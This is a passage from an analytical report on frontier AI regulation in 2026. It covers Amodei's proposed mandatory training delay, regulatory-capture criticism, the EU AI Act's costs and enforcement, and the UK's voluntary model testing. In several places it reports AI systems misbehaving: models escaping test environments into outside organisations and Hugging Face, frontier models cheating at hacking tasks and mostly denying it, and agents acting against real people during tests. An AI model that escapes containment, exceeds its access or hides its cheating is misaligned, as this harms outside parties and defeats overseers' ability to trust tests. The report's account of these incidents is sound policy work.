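Amodei proposes legally requiring developers to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to build its successor. This is meant to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better versions of themselves faster and faster. The wait would not by itself stop a developer from selling the new model, so the developer would mainly lose research.

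Nobody has published an estimate of that cost, but an example shows its rough size. Suppose a developer spends $1 billion a year on research, and its new model would let its researchers do 20% more work than the old one. A 60-day wait would cost it about $33 million worth of research, and a 90-day wait about $49 million. That is 65 to 100 times the cost of 5,000 hours of legal paperwork, which would be about $503,000. If the new model doubled the researchers' output, the loss would be about $164 million to $247 million.

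In the same example, a wait of 60 to 90 days would set research back by 12 to 18 days at the old pace if the model sped up research by 20%, and by the full 60 to 90 days if it doubled the pace. The setback would thus grow with the danger the rule addresses, because a model that greatly speeds up research is the kind most likely to cause runaway improvement. The wait would also recur with each new frontier model, so a developer that produced one every four months would spend half to three-quarters of the year waiting.

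Anthropic has started with smaller steps. It will wait 14 days after training each model that "advances the frontier" before using it in research on improving future models. It also delayed the start of training its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to better protect the model's weights and improve its alignment (how reliably it does what its developers intend). Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. That supports the view that delay, rather than paperwork, is the main burden of strict regulation.

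The legally required 90-day wait might hurt each company less than waiting voluntarily would. A company that stops alone could lose customers, investors and staff, but if every competitor has to stop too, none gains on the others. This is the best commercial argument for putting the wait into law, provided that the law covers all the serious competitors.

### The charge of regulatory capture

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026). The term normally means that an industry controls the agency meant to regulate it. Sacks had suggested in September that the companies' warnings were a political ploy (Hallas, *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players*, 2026). He also asked why companies that wanted to slow down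 needed the government's permission.

Other critics make related arguments. Carney (2026), in *It's not 'regulatory capture' by the AI giants*, says that big companies don't need to capture regulations that they originate themselves. Doescher (2026), in *Why Dario Amodei needs AI regulation for Anthropic to stay on top*, contends that unless Anthropic's revenue keeps accelerating, the company cannot afford to lose an effective oligopoly. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, also objects, but as a supporter of regulation who doesn't trust the company winning the AI race to write the rules.

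A fixed cost takes a larger share of a small company's revenue than of a large one's. An audit that costs $10 million is 2% of revenue for a company that takes in $500 million and 0.1% for one that takes in $10 billion. If the smaller company drops out or grows more slowly, the larger one gains customers, and the added profit may exceed the cost of its own audit.

Revenue thresholds remove much of this effect for start-ups. A company with revenue below $500 million pays nothing for the audits in Illinois, so it becomes more competitive when they cost more. Frontier developers just above the threshold have the most reason to complain, because they pay the full fixed cost with the least revenue to cover it. The threshold could also discourage a promising rival from growing past it. The criticism is therefore plausible for medium-sized frontier developers but mostly wrong for start-ups.

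That defence depends on the thresholds staying the same. The Great American AI Act would impose basic duties from $50 million in revenue, a tenth of the states' threshold for large developers, and officials could adjust the FRONTIER Act's thresholds by rule. A power to block models might also favour established companies, which have safety staff and contacts in Washington. Publishers of open models cannot recall downloaded copies, so they would find it harder to comply with an order to withdraw a model than Anthropic would, since it does not release its weights.

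Amodei's proposed wait is harder to explain as capture. If the law followed Anthropic's voluntary version and applied to models that advance the frontier, it would most often delay whichever company was ahead. Karpf describes Anthropic as the current leader, so it would be asking the government to slow it down while competitors caught up. Anthropic could still profit if the rule persuaded customers and investors that its products were safe. Its share price rose about 8% in early trading on the day of the announcement (Parekh), which suggests that investors did not expect the plan to hurt the company, though they may have doubted that Congress would adopt it.

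The leaked October bill fits the charge better. It would have let developers choose and pay their evaluators, included only a narrow power to block models, and displaced state laws, all of which would have suited a large developer. Safety advocates who wanted stricter rules exposed those weaknesses. Suspicion of Anthropic's motives is therefore a reason to read its proposals closely and have somebody else write the final version, but not in itself a reason to have no law.

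*David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (Bolt, 2026) treats Sacks's question about permission as exposing the AI companies. The question is fair, and Anthropic and OpenAI have partly answered it by delaying their own training. But a voluntary delay binds only the company that chooses it, and the more careful a company is, the further it falls behind its competitors. An agreement among competitors to hold back their products might also breach antitrust law. Government can apply the same rule to every company and punish those that ignore it.

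### Competition with China

Opponents of strict rules argue that if American developers slow down, Chinese developers will overtake them. American law cannot bind a company that trains a model in China for Chinese users. If advanced AI brings military and economic power, a short delay in the United States could have lasting consequences, and rules meant to reduce danger could leave the most capable systems with a government that imposes no comparable limits on itself.

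Amodei accepts part of this. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he rejects stopping or pausing AI development altogether, partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". He proposes slowing American development somewhat while seeking safety agreements with China and keeping the export controls that restrict its supply of advanced chips. The plan relies on those controls to keep the American lead large enough that the US can give up some of it for safety.

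Like the charge of capture, the China argument is much stronger against some rules than others, and it is weak against the three existing state laws. Paperwork costing $33,500 or even $503,000 a year cannot decide a race between companies that spend $100 million or more on one training run. State disclosure laws also apply to Chinese developers that offer frontier models in those states, so they do not favour China in the American market.

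The argument about competition with China is much stronger against a mandatory wait. Suppose the best Chinese developer is three months behind. A wait that delays research by 18 days would use up a fifth of the American lead each time, and one that delays it by the full 90 days would eliminate the lead. Whether the United States could tolerate this depends on the size of the lead, how much each model speeds up the next and whether the export controls work, all of which are uncertain. A law could limit the danger by letting officials shorten the wait if a foreign rival came close, but developers would then have a reason to exaggerate how close it was.

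Slowing down can also protect a lead. Anthropic used part of its six-week delay to make its model weights harder to steal. A foreign government that copied the weights would get the benefit of the training run without paying for it. Such security requirements slow American developers, but they may slow a competitor that relies on theft much more. The same is true of requirements to report stolen weights promptly. The Great American AI Act would require developers to report a theft before anyone had been hurt, which California's law does not.

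## The European Union's binding duties and voluntary code

The European Union has already enacted much of what Congress is still debating. Its AI Act has placed duties on developers of general-purpose models since August 2025. Since August 2026 the European Commission, the EU's executive, has been able to fine developers that neglect those duties and order their models off the market. According to the text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the Act covers any company that places a model on the EU market, wherever it is based, so it binds the same American companies as the state laws do.

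### What the Act requires

The Act requires every developer of a general-purpose model to keep technical documentation for regulators, give companies that build on the model the information they need, adopt a policy for obeying EU copyright law, and publish a summary of its training data. It exempts most open models from the first two requirements.

Four more duties apply to "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". The law presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10^25 operations. A developer can argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission can add models below that threshold. The developer must evaluate the model, including by red-teaming, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents without undue delay, and protect the model and its hardware against intruders.

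If frontier training computation doubles every six months, it takes about 20 months to grow from the Act's threshold of 10^25 operations to the 10^26 threshold in American state law, so European law covers a growing developer well before state law does. The Act also has no revenue threshold, so a start-up that trains a model above 10^25 operations has the same basic duties as Google.

The duty to reduce risk goes further than anything in California's SB 53, which lets a developer decide how much risk to accept as long as it is honest about its framework. A European developer does not need permission to release a model, but the Commission can act before any harm occurs. That makes the Act more precautionary than the three American state laws, although its wording is too general for a developer to tell from the statute alone how much testing is enough.

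### What signing the code does

Independent experts drafted the code of practice in a process that involved nearly 1,000 participants, according to *Regulating General Purpose AI in the EU* (Torchio and Goodger, 2025), a brief for the Brussels think tank European Policy Centre. The Commission published the code on July 10, 2025. Its chapters on transparency and copyright are for all developers of general-purpose models, and its chapter on safety and security is for those whose models pose systemic risk.

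Signing the code is voluntary. A developer that signs can show that it complies with the Act by following the code, and the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* says this will reduce its administrative burden and give it more legal certainty. A developer that does not sign has the same duties under the Act but must show compliance in another way. The Commission's *General FAQ* suggests that such a developer compare its own measures with the code's and explain any gaps. Developers that do not sign can also expect more requests for information and for access to their models, because officials will know less about what they do.

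Under the safety chapter, a developer must write a safety framework, identify and analyse the risks of each model, and go ahead only if it judges those risks acceptable by criteria set in advance. It must also send a report on each model to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. Outside experts must evaluate a new model unless it is similarly safe to one that already complies. This requirement is close to the outside checks that California and New York dropped, but it covers the model, whereas the check in Illinois covers whether the company follows its own framework.

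The EU's incident-reporting rules are also broader than the American ones. A developer has two days to make a first report of a serious disruption to critical infrastructure and five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, such as the theft of model weights. SB 53 does not require developers to report a theft alone.

Torchio and Goodger record that the final version dropped protections for whistleblowers and assessments of whether a developer's measures were adequate. They also criticise the rule that developers need to complete their reports only when they release a model, because regulators may then learn of a dangerous capability too late. SB 53 does better here because it requires confidential summaries about models in internal use.

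### How much of it developers already did

The code's cost depends on how much of it was new. *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang and colleagues, 2025), a study from Oxford's AI Governance Initiative, compared each measure in the code's safety commitments with the published safety frameworks, model reports and similar documents of more than a dozen companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon. For most of the measures, the study found relevant passages from at least five companies.

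This is good evidence that the drafters did not invent their demands. It also supports Anthropic's remark about SB 53 that such laws mostly formalise what careful companies already do. But five companies out of more than a dozen is fewer than half, so several companies' documents may have contained nothing relevant to a typical measure. Even where a document has a relevant passage, the company may have promised less than the measure requires, or may not keep its promise. Stelling and colleagues say that their comparison does not indicate legal compliance.

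The study compared companies with the code's third draft, and the final version came out a day before the study did. Since the final version removed some requirements, the overlap may now be somewhat larger. The study suggests that the leading companies would need to make modest changes to their practices, while companies with thin frameworks would need to do substantial work.

### Who signed and who refused

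The Commission lists 21 full signatories. They include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft and OpenAI from the United States, and Mistral AI and Aleph Alpha from Europe. None of the leading Chinese developers is on the list.

Google signed, but its president of global affairs, Kent Walker, warned that the Act and the code could slow AI development in Europe and expose trade secrets.

Meta refused to sign the code. Joel Kaplan, its chief global affairs officer, said in July 2025 that the code created legal uncertainty for developers and went far beyond the Act. The claim that it goes beyond the Act has some basis, because the Act requires developers to evaluate their models but does not require outside evaluators, whereas the code normally does. Legal uncertainty is harder to accept as a reason for not signing, because Meta must now meet the same general duties without an agreed way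 of doing so. However, because Meta publishes open models, it had more reason than most developers to worry about promising to control risks after release.

Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. It said that other parts of the Act and the code would badly harm innovation and that the copyright provisions went too far. According to the Commission's page, xAI must show compliance on transparency and copyright by other means. xAI evidently found the safety chapter tolerable despite its strong objections to the rest, which is some evidence that the safety duties are not the most expensive part. Its signature is weak evidence of what it will do, though, because the company met California's law with a short and general framework.

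### Reworking The Future Society's estimate

The best-documented estimate of what European duties would cost a frontier developer is in The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023), which shows its calculations. Published before the Act was final, it estimates the cost of complying with the European Parliament's draft article, the strictest version then under negotiation. The Future Society is a non-profit that campaigns for stronger AI rules, and it used the result to argue for them.

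| Training computation | 10^24 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal evaluation | €362,500 | €483,000 | €644,000 |
| Outside evaluation | €101,000 | €138,000 | €410,000 |
| Documentation and quality management | €360,000 | €360,000 | €360,000 |
| Total | €824,000 | €981,000 | €1,414,000 |
| Investment in the model | €61 million | €234 million | €1,993 million |
| Compliance as a share | 1.34% | 0.42% | 0.07% |

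The internal evaluation of the smallest model takes five extra people three months. Three are legal or operations staff paid €200,000 a year, and two are researchers paid €424,906, the highest salary The Future Society could find in Anthropic's job advertisements. Each tenfold increase in computation lengthens the work by a third.

The Future Society assumes that outside experts charge $3,000 a day and work ten days for each month of evaluation. Evaluation takes one month for the smallest model and three for the largest. It also assumes that 10% of the smallest models and 90% of the largest would fail and need a second evaluation.

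The assumptions about wages and repeated tests are fairly generous, but the number of people is more doubtful. The estimate excludes the red-teaming that companies already did. This is correct in principle, but it makes the result depend on how much of that testing would have met the legal standard. If the largest model needed fifty extra people instead of five, the total would rise to about €7.2 million, or 0.36% of the investment.

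The way training cost is measured affects the percentage more. The Future Society counted the full purchase price of the chips, reasoning that leading developers have to buy them, but a developer can use the same chips for its next model. SB 1047 used the cloud price of the computation and set its threshold at $100 million. For a training run at that threshold, €1.4 million is about 1.5% of the cost, some twenty times the published share, and the version with fifty people comes to nearly 8%. The first share is still small, and the second would be noticeable but hardly enough to stop a project.

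The final law differs from the version for which The Future Society estimated compliance costs. A model trained with 10^24 operations now falls below the threshold for systemic risk, so its developer normally does not have to run evaluations. The Act also does not require developers of general-purpose models to have the quality management system that accounts for €330,000 of the estimated documentation cost. The remaining cost for such a model is at most €30,000 for documents, or 0.05% of the investment, so the 1.34% figure does not apply to its developer.

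For larger models, complying with the final law may cost more than the estimate in other ways, because The Future Society left out the costs of protecting model weights, reporting incidents and writing a copyright policy. Protecting model weights could easily cost the most.

It also left out delay and legal risk, two of the five parts of the compliance burden. If evaluating the largest model delayed its release by one month, and the developer's investors expected a return of 10% a year, tying up €1,993 million for that month would cost about €16.6 million, nearly twelve times the whole estimate, not counting lost sales. The legal risk is also far greater than in California. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (WSGR's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026)). For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, that maximum is €300 million,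 compared with $1 million for each violation of SB 53.

### Where the 17% and €400,000 figures came from

A much higher estimate, that AI rules add 17% to the cost of a system, has circulated since 2021. It comes from a study by the Centre for European Policy Studies (CEPS), a Brussels think tank, and the consultancies ICF and Wavestone. The Commission ordered the study to support its first proposal for the Act.

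One study estimated compliance costs for a hypothetical AI system that cost €170,000 to develop and that the Act would class as high-risk. This class covers particular uses, such as screening job applicants or helping decide who gets a loan. Complying with the five duties in the estimate would cost €29,277, or 17% of the development cost. The largest items were accuracy and robustness, at €10,733, and human oversight, at €7,764.

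The percentage applies only to a company that would otherwise have done none of this work. CEPS researchers stressed this in a clarification later in 2021, after others had begun quoting the number as the general cost of regulation. They added that most AI systems would not be high-risk.

The €400,000 figure comes from another part of the same study. A company without a quality management system (internal procedures for checking its own work) might spend €193,000 to €330,000 to create one and €71,400 a year to maintain it. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank that generally opposes strict technology rules, added a year's maintenance to the top of that range and warned in July 2021 that a small business with one high-risk system could pay up to €400,000. The sum is correct, but most of it is a cost per company, so a business with ten high-risk systems would not have to build ten sets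 of procedures.

As people repeated both figures, they dropped the conditions attached to them. "A high-risk system made by a company with no controls" became "an AI system", and American opponents of state laws have since quoted the 17% as though it applied to those laws too. The 17% cannot describe any frontier law, because the study did not estimate the cost of duties for general-purpose models. The Commission's 2021 proposal contained none, and legislators added them later in the negotiations.

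The Future Society's estimate shows that the 17% figure is a poor guide to costs for expensive models. The estimate's €360,000 for documentation and quality management comes from the Commission's 2021 impact assessment, which drew on the CEPS study. For a model that costs €2 billion, the same kind of expense comes to 0.02%. Applying 17% to a $100 million training run would give a cost of $17 million, about eleven times The Future Society's whole estimate for a model of 10^26 operations.

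The number is more reasonable for the businesses it was about. A small company selling one hiring tool could well face a double-digit percentage. In *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the European Parliament and Council conceded that the high-risk rules had run into trouble, with late technical standards and late arrangements for checking products producing "a compliance burden that is heavier than expected".

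### What the simplification package changed

That regulation, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on July 27, 2026. It postponed the high-risk duties for sensitive uses such as hiring from August 2026 to December 2027, and the duties for AI in regulated products to August 2028. So the duties behind the 17% figure have not yet taken effect.

*Digital Omnibus on AI*, a guide to the changes, confirms that the duties for general-purpose models still apply to frontier developers. The postponed rules are mostly for companies that build or use particular applications, so headlines about Europe delaying its AI Act are misleading in this respect.

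The package did change who supervises some of the developers' products. If a company builds both a model and the system that runs on it, such as a chatbot, the AI Office alone now oversees that system, according to CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force*. This could save OpenAI or Google some effort, because they deal with one office instead of authorities in 27 countries. This arrangement resembles the single national regulator that American companies have asked Congress for.

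In return, the AI Office gained the power to impose stronger penalties. According to the guide, it can charge up to 5% of average daily turnover for each day that a breach continues. At that rate, the payments would exceed a fine of 3% of annual turnover after about 219 days. These powers appear to apply to the products, since the Commission had separate powers over the models.

### Enforcement since August 2026

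Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to demand documents, test a model, order a developer to reduce a risk, and impose fines. According to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, its evaluators may also see source code. Procedural rules for these evaluations were ready on July 20 (Sorainen, *European Legal Update*, 2026), and at the end of that month the Commission presented an enforcement team of 38 people (McNeil, *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team*, 2026).

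The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler writes that a "simple request" was less simple than its name implied, and that developers of models with systemic risk received additional questions. He described the office's approach before August as very cooperative. Mätzler is a lawyer who represents developers, so he knows the work well but also earns his living from it.

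The Commission's tone changed after the summer's accidents, which included the OpenAI break-in at the model-sharing platform Hugging Face and an Anthropic model gaining access to three outside organisations during testing. On September 11 a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, told developers to "get their house in order" and said that in extreme cases the Commission could recall a model (Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

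OpenAI and Anthropic had handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests, according to a Euronews story cited in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). The requests covered security, outside evaluation and how developers monitor the use of their models. In November the Commission asked both companies how many incidents there had been, where the EU was affected and what they had changed since. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

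By early December the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic but had not opened either. Stanciuc (2026), summarising a Bloomberg report in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, writes that the decision could come that month or slip to January. Officially, the Commission said only that it was assessing the companies' replies.

Lawyers doubt that the AI Act covers the two accidents, because both happened during tests and the Act exempts research, testing and development that take place before a model reaches the market. But the Act requires developers to assess systemic risks that may come from the "development" of their models, a requirement that would mean little if everything before release were exempt. People familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg that the accidents could count as a failure of risk assessment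 during internal research.

The Commission's reading seems to fit the law's purpose better, since an agent that breaks into a company's servers does the same damage whether or not its developer has started selling it. But the exemption is broadly worded, and a court could side with the companies. If it does, Europe's rules will have a gap at the same stage of development as the one Torchio and Goodger criticised in the code.

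Even without a ruling, the requests have given officials a way to ask questions, which California's emergency office lacked. It is less certain whether they can check the answers. In an open letter that Uuk describes, The Future Society and two other groups complained that the most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves. They want the EU to be able to verify claims about computation and test results. A team of 38 is small for that work, since a single developer's evaluation might need five people for several months.

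### Whether Europeans get models late

Opponents of strict rules often say that Europeans already pay for them by waiting for new products. Some of the delays are real.

| Product | First release | Release in the EU | Main legal issue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's Bard chatbot | March 2023 | July 2023 | Privacy law |
| Meta's Llama models that process images | September 2024 | Withheld | Privacy law, and "unpredictable" regulation in general |
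| Apple Intelligence on iPhones | October 2024 | Spring 2025 | Competition rules for large platforms |
| OpenAI's Sora video generator | December 2024 | February 2025 | None stated in detail |

A breach of the AI Act's model duties cannot have caused any of these delays, because they all began before those duties applied in August 2025. Ireland's data protection regulator questioned Google about Bard, and in June 2024 it persuaded Meta to pause training on Europeans' posts. Apple blamed the Digital Markets Act, which requires the largest platforms to work with competitors' products. Sora was also late in the United Kingdom, which has no equivalent of the AI Act.

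A company might still have held a product back in anticipation of the Act, or because several European laws together made a launch unattractive. Meta's complaint about unpredictability was broad enough to include such reasons. These effects are hard to separate, and companies have a reason to blame whichever law they are lobbying against.

Launches after August 2025 are a better test. OpenAI released GPT-5 in Europe and the United States on the same day, five days after the model duties took effect, so the duties did not make a simultaneous launch impractical. But the Commission could not yet fine anyone, and it had promised signatories a lenient first year. A stronger test began in August 2026, when the possibility of fines first gave developers that were unsure of their compliance a financial reason to wait.

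Other countries' laws can keep models from Europeans too, as the American export order on Anthropic's Fable 5 did in June 2026.

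## The United Kingdom's testing without a statute

The United Kingdom, which left the EU in 2020, has no frontier AI law. Existing regulators oversee particular uses of AI, and a government body, the AI Security Institute, tests frontier models if their developers agree. Unlike the European Commission, the British government cannot require a developer to hand over documents or let it test a model.

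### Regulators for uses of AI

*From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025) traces the UK's approach to the "pro-innovation" strategy of the post-Brexit Conservative governments. A July 2022 policy paper proposed to "regulate the use of AI rather than the technology itself". It asked existing regulators to focus on high risks rather than hypothetical ones, and to prefer guidance and voluntary measures to new burdens. A bank that uses AI therefore answers to the financial regulator, and a company that feeds personal data into a model answers to the data protection regulator.

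Regulating AI by industry can create a patchwork, much as regulating it by state does in America. As Ritchie and colleagues note, the government conceded in 2021 that regulators might contradict one another and that their overlapping powers might burden companies unnecessarily. MPs on the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee still backed the approach in May 2024, in *We must fundamentally change the way we think about Artificial Intelligence*. The approach works worst for catastrophic risk, because a model that could help someone make a biological weapon does not belong to any one industry.

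### What companies promised at Seoul

For frontier models, the government relied on promises from companies. In May 2024 it co-hosted a summit in Seoul at which 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The signatories included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI and China's Zhipu AI, and four more companies joined later.

Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025. The framework had to set thresholds at which a severe risk would become intolerable and explain how the company would stay below them. Each company also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below those thresholds. On paper, this promise goes further than California's SB 53, which contains no such ban, but each company chose its own thresholds.

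The companies also promised to be open about how they kept these commitments, except where openness would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets to a degree out of proportion to the public benefit. They agreed to explain how, "if at all", outsiders such as governments took part in assessing risks.

These commitments name no regulator and set out no procedure for deciding whether a company has kept them, so a company that breaks them faces no penalty beyond bad publicity.

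In March 2025, a month after the deadline, METR counted twelve companies with published frameworks, all among the 20 signatories. The twelve included the leading American developers, so the publication rate among frontier developers was higher than the overall 60%. However, xAI had published only a draft, and it then missed its own deadline for finalizing the framework. Zhipu AI and France's Mistral AI were among the eight signatories with no framework on METR's list.

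### The dispute over Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its most capable model, on March 25, 2025, without the usual document describing its safety tests. A short version followed about three weeks later and a fuller one at the end of April. Google said that the first release had been "experimental".

In August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter, organised by the campaign group PauseAI, accusing Google of breaking the Seoul commitments. Google replied that it was keeping the commitments and that outside testers, including the AI Security Institute, had examined the model, but according to TIME, the institute received the model only after its release.

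The parliamentarians were right that people had used the model for weeks before they could read about the tests. But the commitments set no deadline for reporting on a particular model and do not say whether an experimental release counts, so Google could defend its conduct without disputing the dates. California's SB 53 has since required developers to publish their reports by the day of release.

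### What the institute can see

The government founded the institute in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and renamed it in February 2025. It has more than 100 technical staff, including former senior employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and it tells job applicants that it has "priority access to top models". The Commission's enforcement team, which has far greater powers, started with 38 people.

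Some companies give the institute more access to their models than they give the public. Its testers have used OpenAI models with the safeguards against misuse for hacking switched off. This lets them measure what an attacker could do after stealing a model or defeating its protections, which a regulator could not measure from a developer's documents alone.

The institute needs developers' consent for all of this. MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee wrote in *Guardrails for growth* (November 18, 2026) that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access before release, disclosure of incidents, or action when the institute and a company disagree about safety. A developer could still release a model that the institute's testers found too dangerous.

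At the first AI summit, held at Bletchley Park in November 2023, leading developers agreed to testing before release. By the following May, the institute had been unable to get some developers' models, according to a committee report described in Rowe's *MPs on AI*. MPs wanted the next government to name the companies that had refused.

The institute's access to models may also depend on the US government. In October 2026 the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) announced that the institute was testing the latest models "following work with leading AI developers and the US Government". When the US Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from Anthropic's Fable 5 that June, the ban as written also covered British testers. Even if a British statute compelled a developer to cooperate, it could not lift a US export order.

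### Tests published in 2025 and 2026

The AI Security Institute had tested more than 30 models by December 2025, but until then it had shared its results mainly with the government and the companies, according to its *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* was its first public account of the trends. In some areas, performance was doubling every eight months. Models completed apprentice-level hacking tasks about half the time, up from about a tenth in early 2024. According to the government's announcement, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, no model had shown harmful or spontaneous behaviour in the tests.

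In July 2026 the institute reported more worrying results. All five frontier models it tested cheated at hacking tasks, and most would not admit it when asked (Constantin 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*). A regulator that relies on tests can therefore overestimate how capable a model is if the model cheats, and how safe it is if it hides what it did.

The institute also builds simulated computer networks for models to attack. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete a simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company. The institute then built harder networks with advice from the National Cyber Security Centre. The hardest, Zero Energy, has stronger security and no planted way in. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported on December 1 that these two OpenAI models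 had solved it in every completed run, without human help. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had failed every time. The safeguards were off, so the test measured the models' abilities, not what an ordinary customer could get them to do.

In another study, the best recent open models matched the hacking ability of closed models released four to seven months earlier, down from a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025. The gap gives governments a rough idea of how soon after a dangerous ability first appears anyone will be able to download a model that has it.

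The AI Security Institute paused its most dangerous evaluations after agents in one of its cyber tests acted against real people (*Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities*, 2026).

The institute's publication of the cheating results is some evidence that it is willing to embarrass companies even though it depends on their goodwill. But the public cannot know what it has chosen not to publish, and its findings do not oblige developers to do anything.

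### The bill that has not arrived

The Labour Party won the July 2024 election after promising binding rules for the few companies that develop the most powerful models. The King's Speech that month, which sets out a government's plans, repeated the aim but listed no bill. In November the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, said legislation within a year would make the companies' voluntary commitments binding and give the institute more independence. In January 2025, *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) still listed the United Kingdom among the places due to legislate that year.

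In February 2025 the Guardian reported that ministers had postponed the bill because they wanted to stay in line with the new Trump administration and feared making the country less attractive to AI companies. By June they were planning a broader bill that would also deal with copyright, which meant waiting at least another year. Copyright had set AI companies against musicians, writers and publishers, so adding it made the frontier rules harder to pass.

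Because the government never published a draft bill, companies had no clauses to criticise and no one could estimate compliance costs. Industry's clearest objection was to testing. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, told Politico in 2024 that AI companies could not jump through hoops in every country. This international version of the patchwork argument is stronger against repeated tests of the same model than against a duty to share existing results.

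Andy Burnham became prime minister in July 2026, the month OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. In September Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, asked the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, whether voluntary commitments were still enough (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). Ten days later the human rights committee called for a new AI law and an oversight body "with teeth" (Woollacott, *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law*, 2026).

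Narayan replied to such demands that he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". He argued that copyright law already made it illegal to develop a frontier language model in Britain. John Buyers, a lawyer quoted in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026), said Narayan was overstating the law. A developer that trains on unlicensed material risks a lawsuit from the owners, but that is different from a ban. Copyright law also does little about models trained abroad. Getty Images dropped the training claim in its case against the image company Stability AI because it had no evidence that the training took place in Britain.

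Narayan sounded more open to legislation on October 12. "We will legislate wherever necessary", he said in Narayan (2026), *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, but he added that the government would not look to law alone. The government said it would consider reporting of serious AI incidents and near misses through the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. That could cover near misses, which California's law mostly does not, as the OpenAI break-in showed. But as the government describes it, the bill mainly covers essential services, data centres and IT providers. Model developers would have to report an escape from their own tests only if the bill's rules also applied to them.

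The business committee wanted much more. In its November report, it identified ten gaps, including the lack of any legal power to obtain models, verify safety claims, require incident reports or stop a release. The committee also said a legal duty on developers to prevent harm might be needed. Such a duty would be more precautionary than anything in the American state laws.

On November 30, at Burnham's request, the institute published a letter warning him that current safety techniques had "significant limitations" and that no reliable evidence showed they would be adequate for much more capable systems (The Straits Times, *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, 2026). Yet he only asked companies to be transparent and offered them the institute's help with testing (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). He hopes the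 G20 countries will agree on AI safety principles, including independent checks, while Britain leads the group in 2027. He did not announce a frontier AI bill, and Khan objected in *The UK Is Dangerously Unprepared For AI* (2026) that "principles are not laws".

### What consent costs and what it buys

Britain has no frontier AI law, so developers pay almost nothing for legal compliance there, though voluntary testing still takes some of their time. If five employees spent two weeks helping the institute test one model, the 400 hours would cost about $40,000 at the lawyer's wage of $100.61 an hour, or $400,000 at $1,000 an hour. Taxpayers pay for the testing, whereas New York and Illinois charge large developers for the cost of oversight.

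The lack of a UK statute saves developers less than it did in 2024. The largest developers now write frameworks for California, and many follow the EU's code, so a British law that accepted the same documents would add little work. Repeated testing, delays and a power to block releases would be a greater burden.

Supporters of the voluntary approach argue that testers get more from companies that cooperate willingly than from companies compelled by law. A useful test needs early access, computing time and engineers willing to explain how a model works. A company that fears a fine may send lawyers instead and hand over only what the law requires. The government says close working relationships have helped companies fix problems, and willing developers have gone as far as giving testers access to models without safeguards.

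One objection to voluntary testing is that it fails with the developer least willing to cooperate, who may also be the one most in need of testing. A company can also cooperate for years and then refuse testing of a single model when a bad result would delay a valuable launch. Europe's experience gives this objection some support, since the AI Office had to use its formal powers when the documents that OpenAI and Anthropic volunteered proved insufficient.

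Britain would have less leverage than the EU if it legislated. The business committee noted that most of the leading developers are based in the United States and China, beyond British jurisdiction. Parliament could, like the EU, regulate any model offered in the country, but a company that objected would lose fewer customers by leaving Britain than by leaving the EU. That is a reason to keep any British duties modest and close to those elsewhere.

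Voluntary testing can also be combined with legal powers. Ritchie and colleagues propose a flexible regulator for the most advanced AI development, working from broad principles. If Parliament gave such a regulator the power to demand a model before release, the institute could still test by agreement in most cases, and developers would know that refusing would only delay the test.

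## What the lighter laws cost and what they caught in 2026

Supporters of light-touch regulation claim that it costs developers little and still gives the public useful oversight. Experience in 2026 offers a first test of both claims, but only for California's SB 53, because New York's law and the first Illinois duties do not start until January 2027.

### What companies have disclosed about cost

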